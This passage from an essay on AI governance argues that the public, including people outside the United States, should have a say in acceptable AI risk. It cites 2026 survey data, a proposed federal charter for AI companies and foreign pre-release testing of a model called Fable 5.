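Experts can help estimate how likely a model is to cause harm, but their expertise cannot settle how much risk people should accept in return for cheaper software or faster medical research. That is partly a question of values, and the people who would suffer the harm have a strong claim to a say in it.

Americans seem to want more control over AI. In a 2026 Annenberg survey, 65 per cent said the government had done too little to regulate it, as did 53 per cent of Republicans, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). In one November exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026). These figures are good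 evidence that voters want rules, but not of how they would handle a particular model. Many voters may have been thinking about data centres near their homes.

The public could set the acceptable level of risk by law and leave regulators to apply it to each model. A framework from Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, would require federal approval before high-risk systems are released. It would also require AI companies to have a public charter, renewed every ten years, and to include a union representative, a public-interest advocate and a technical safety specialist on their boards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). These directors could learn about a dangerous model before the public did, but the other directors might outvote them.

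None of this gives people outside the United States a say, although an attack made with an American model could hit a hospital in any country. In June they had no say when the company released Fable 5 or when the US government cut off their access to it. A US regulator that answers only to American voters may give too little weight to damage abroad, much as a company does with damage it doesn't pay for.

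Consulting other countries is more practical than giving each one a veto, which would let a single mistaken refusal block a useful defensive tool. AISI's tests of Fable 5 show that a foreign government's experts can examine an American model before release. A US law could require developers to give qualified foreign institutes similar access, count harm abroad when deciding whether to block a model, and warn other governments when a danger could reach their citizens.
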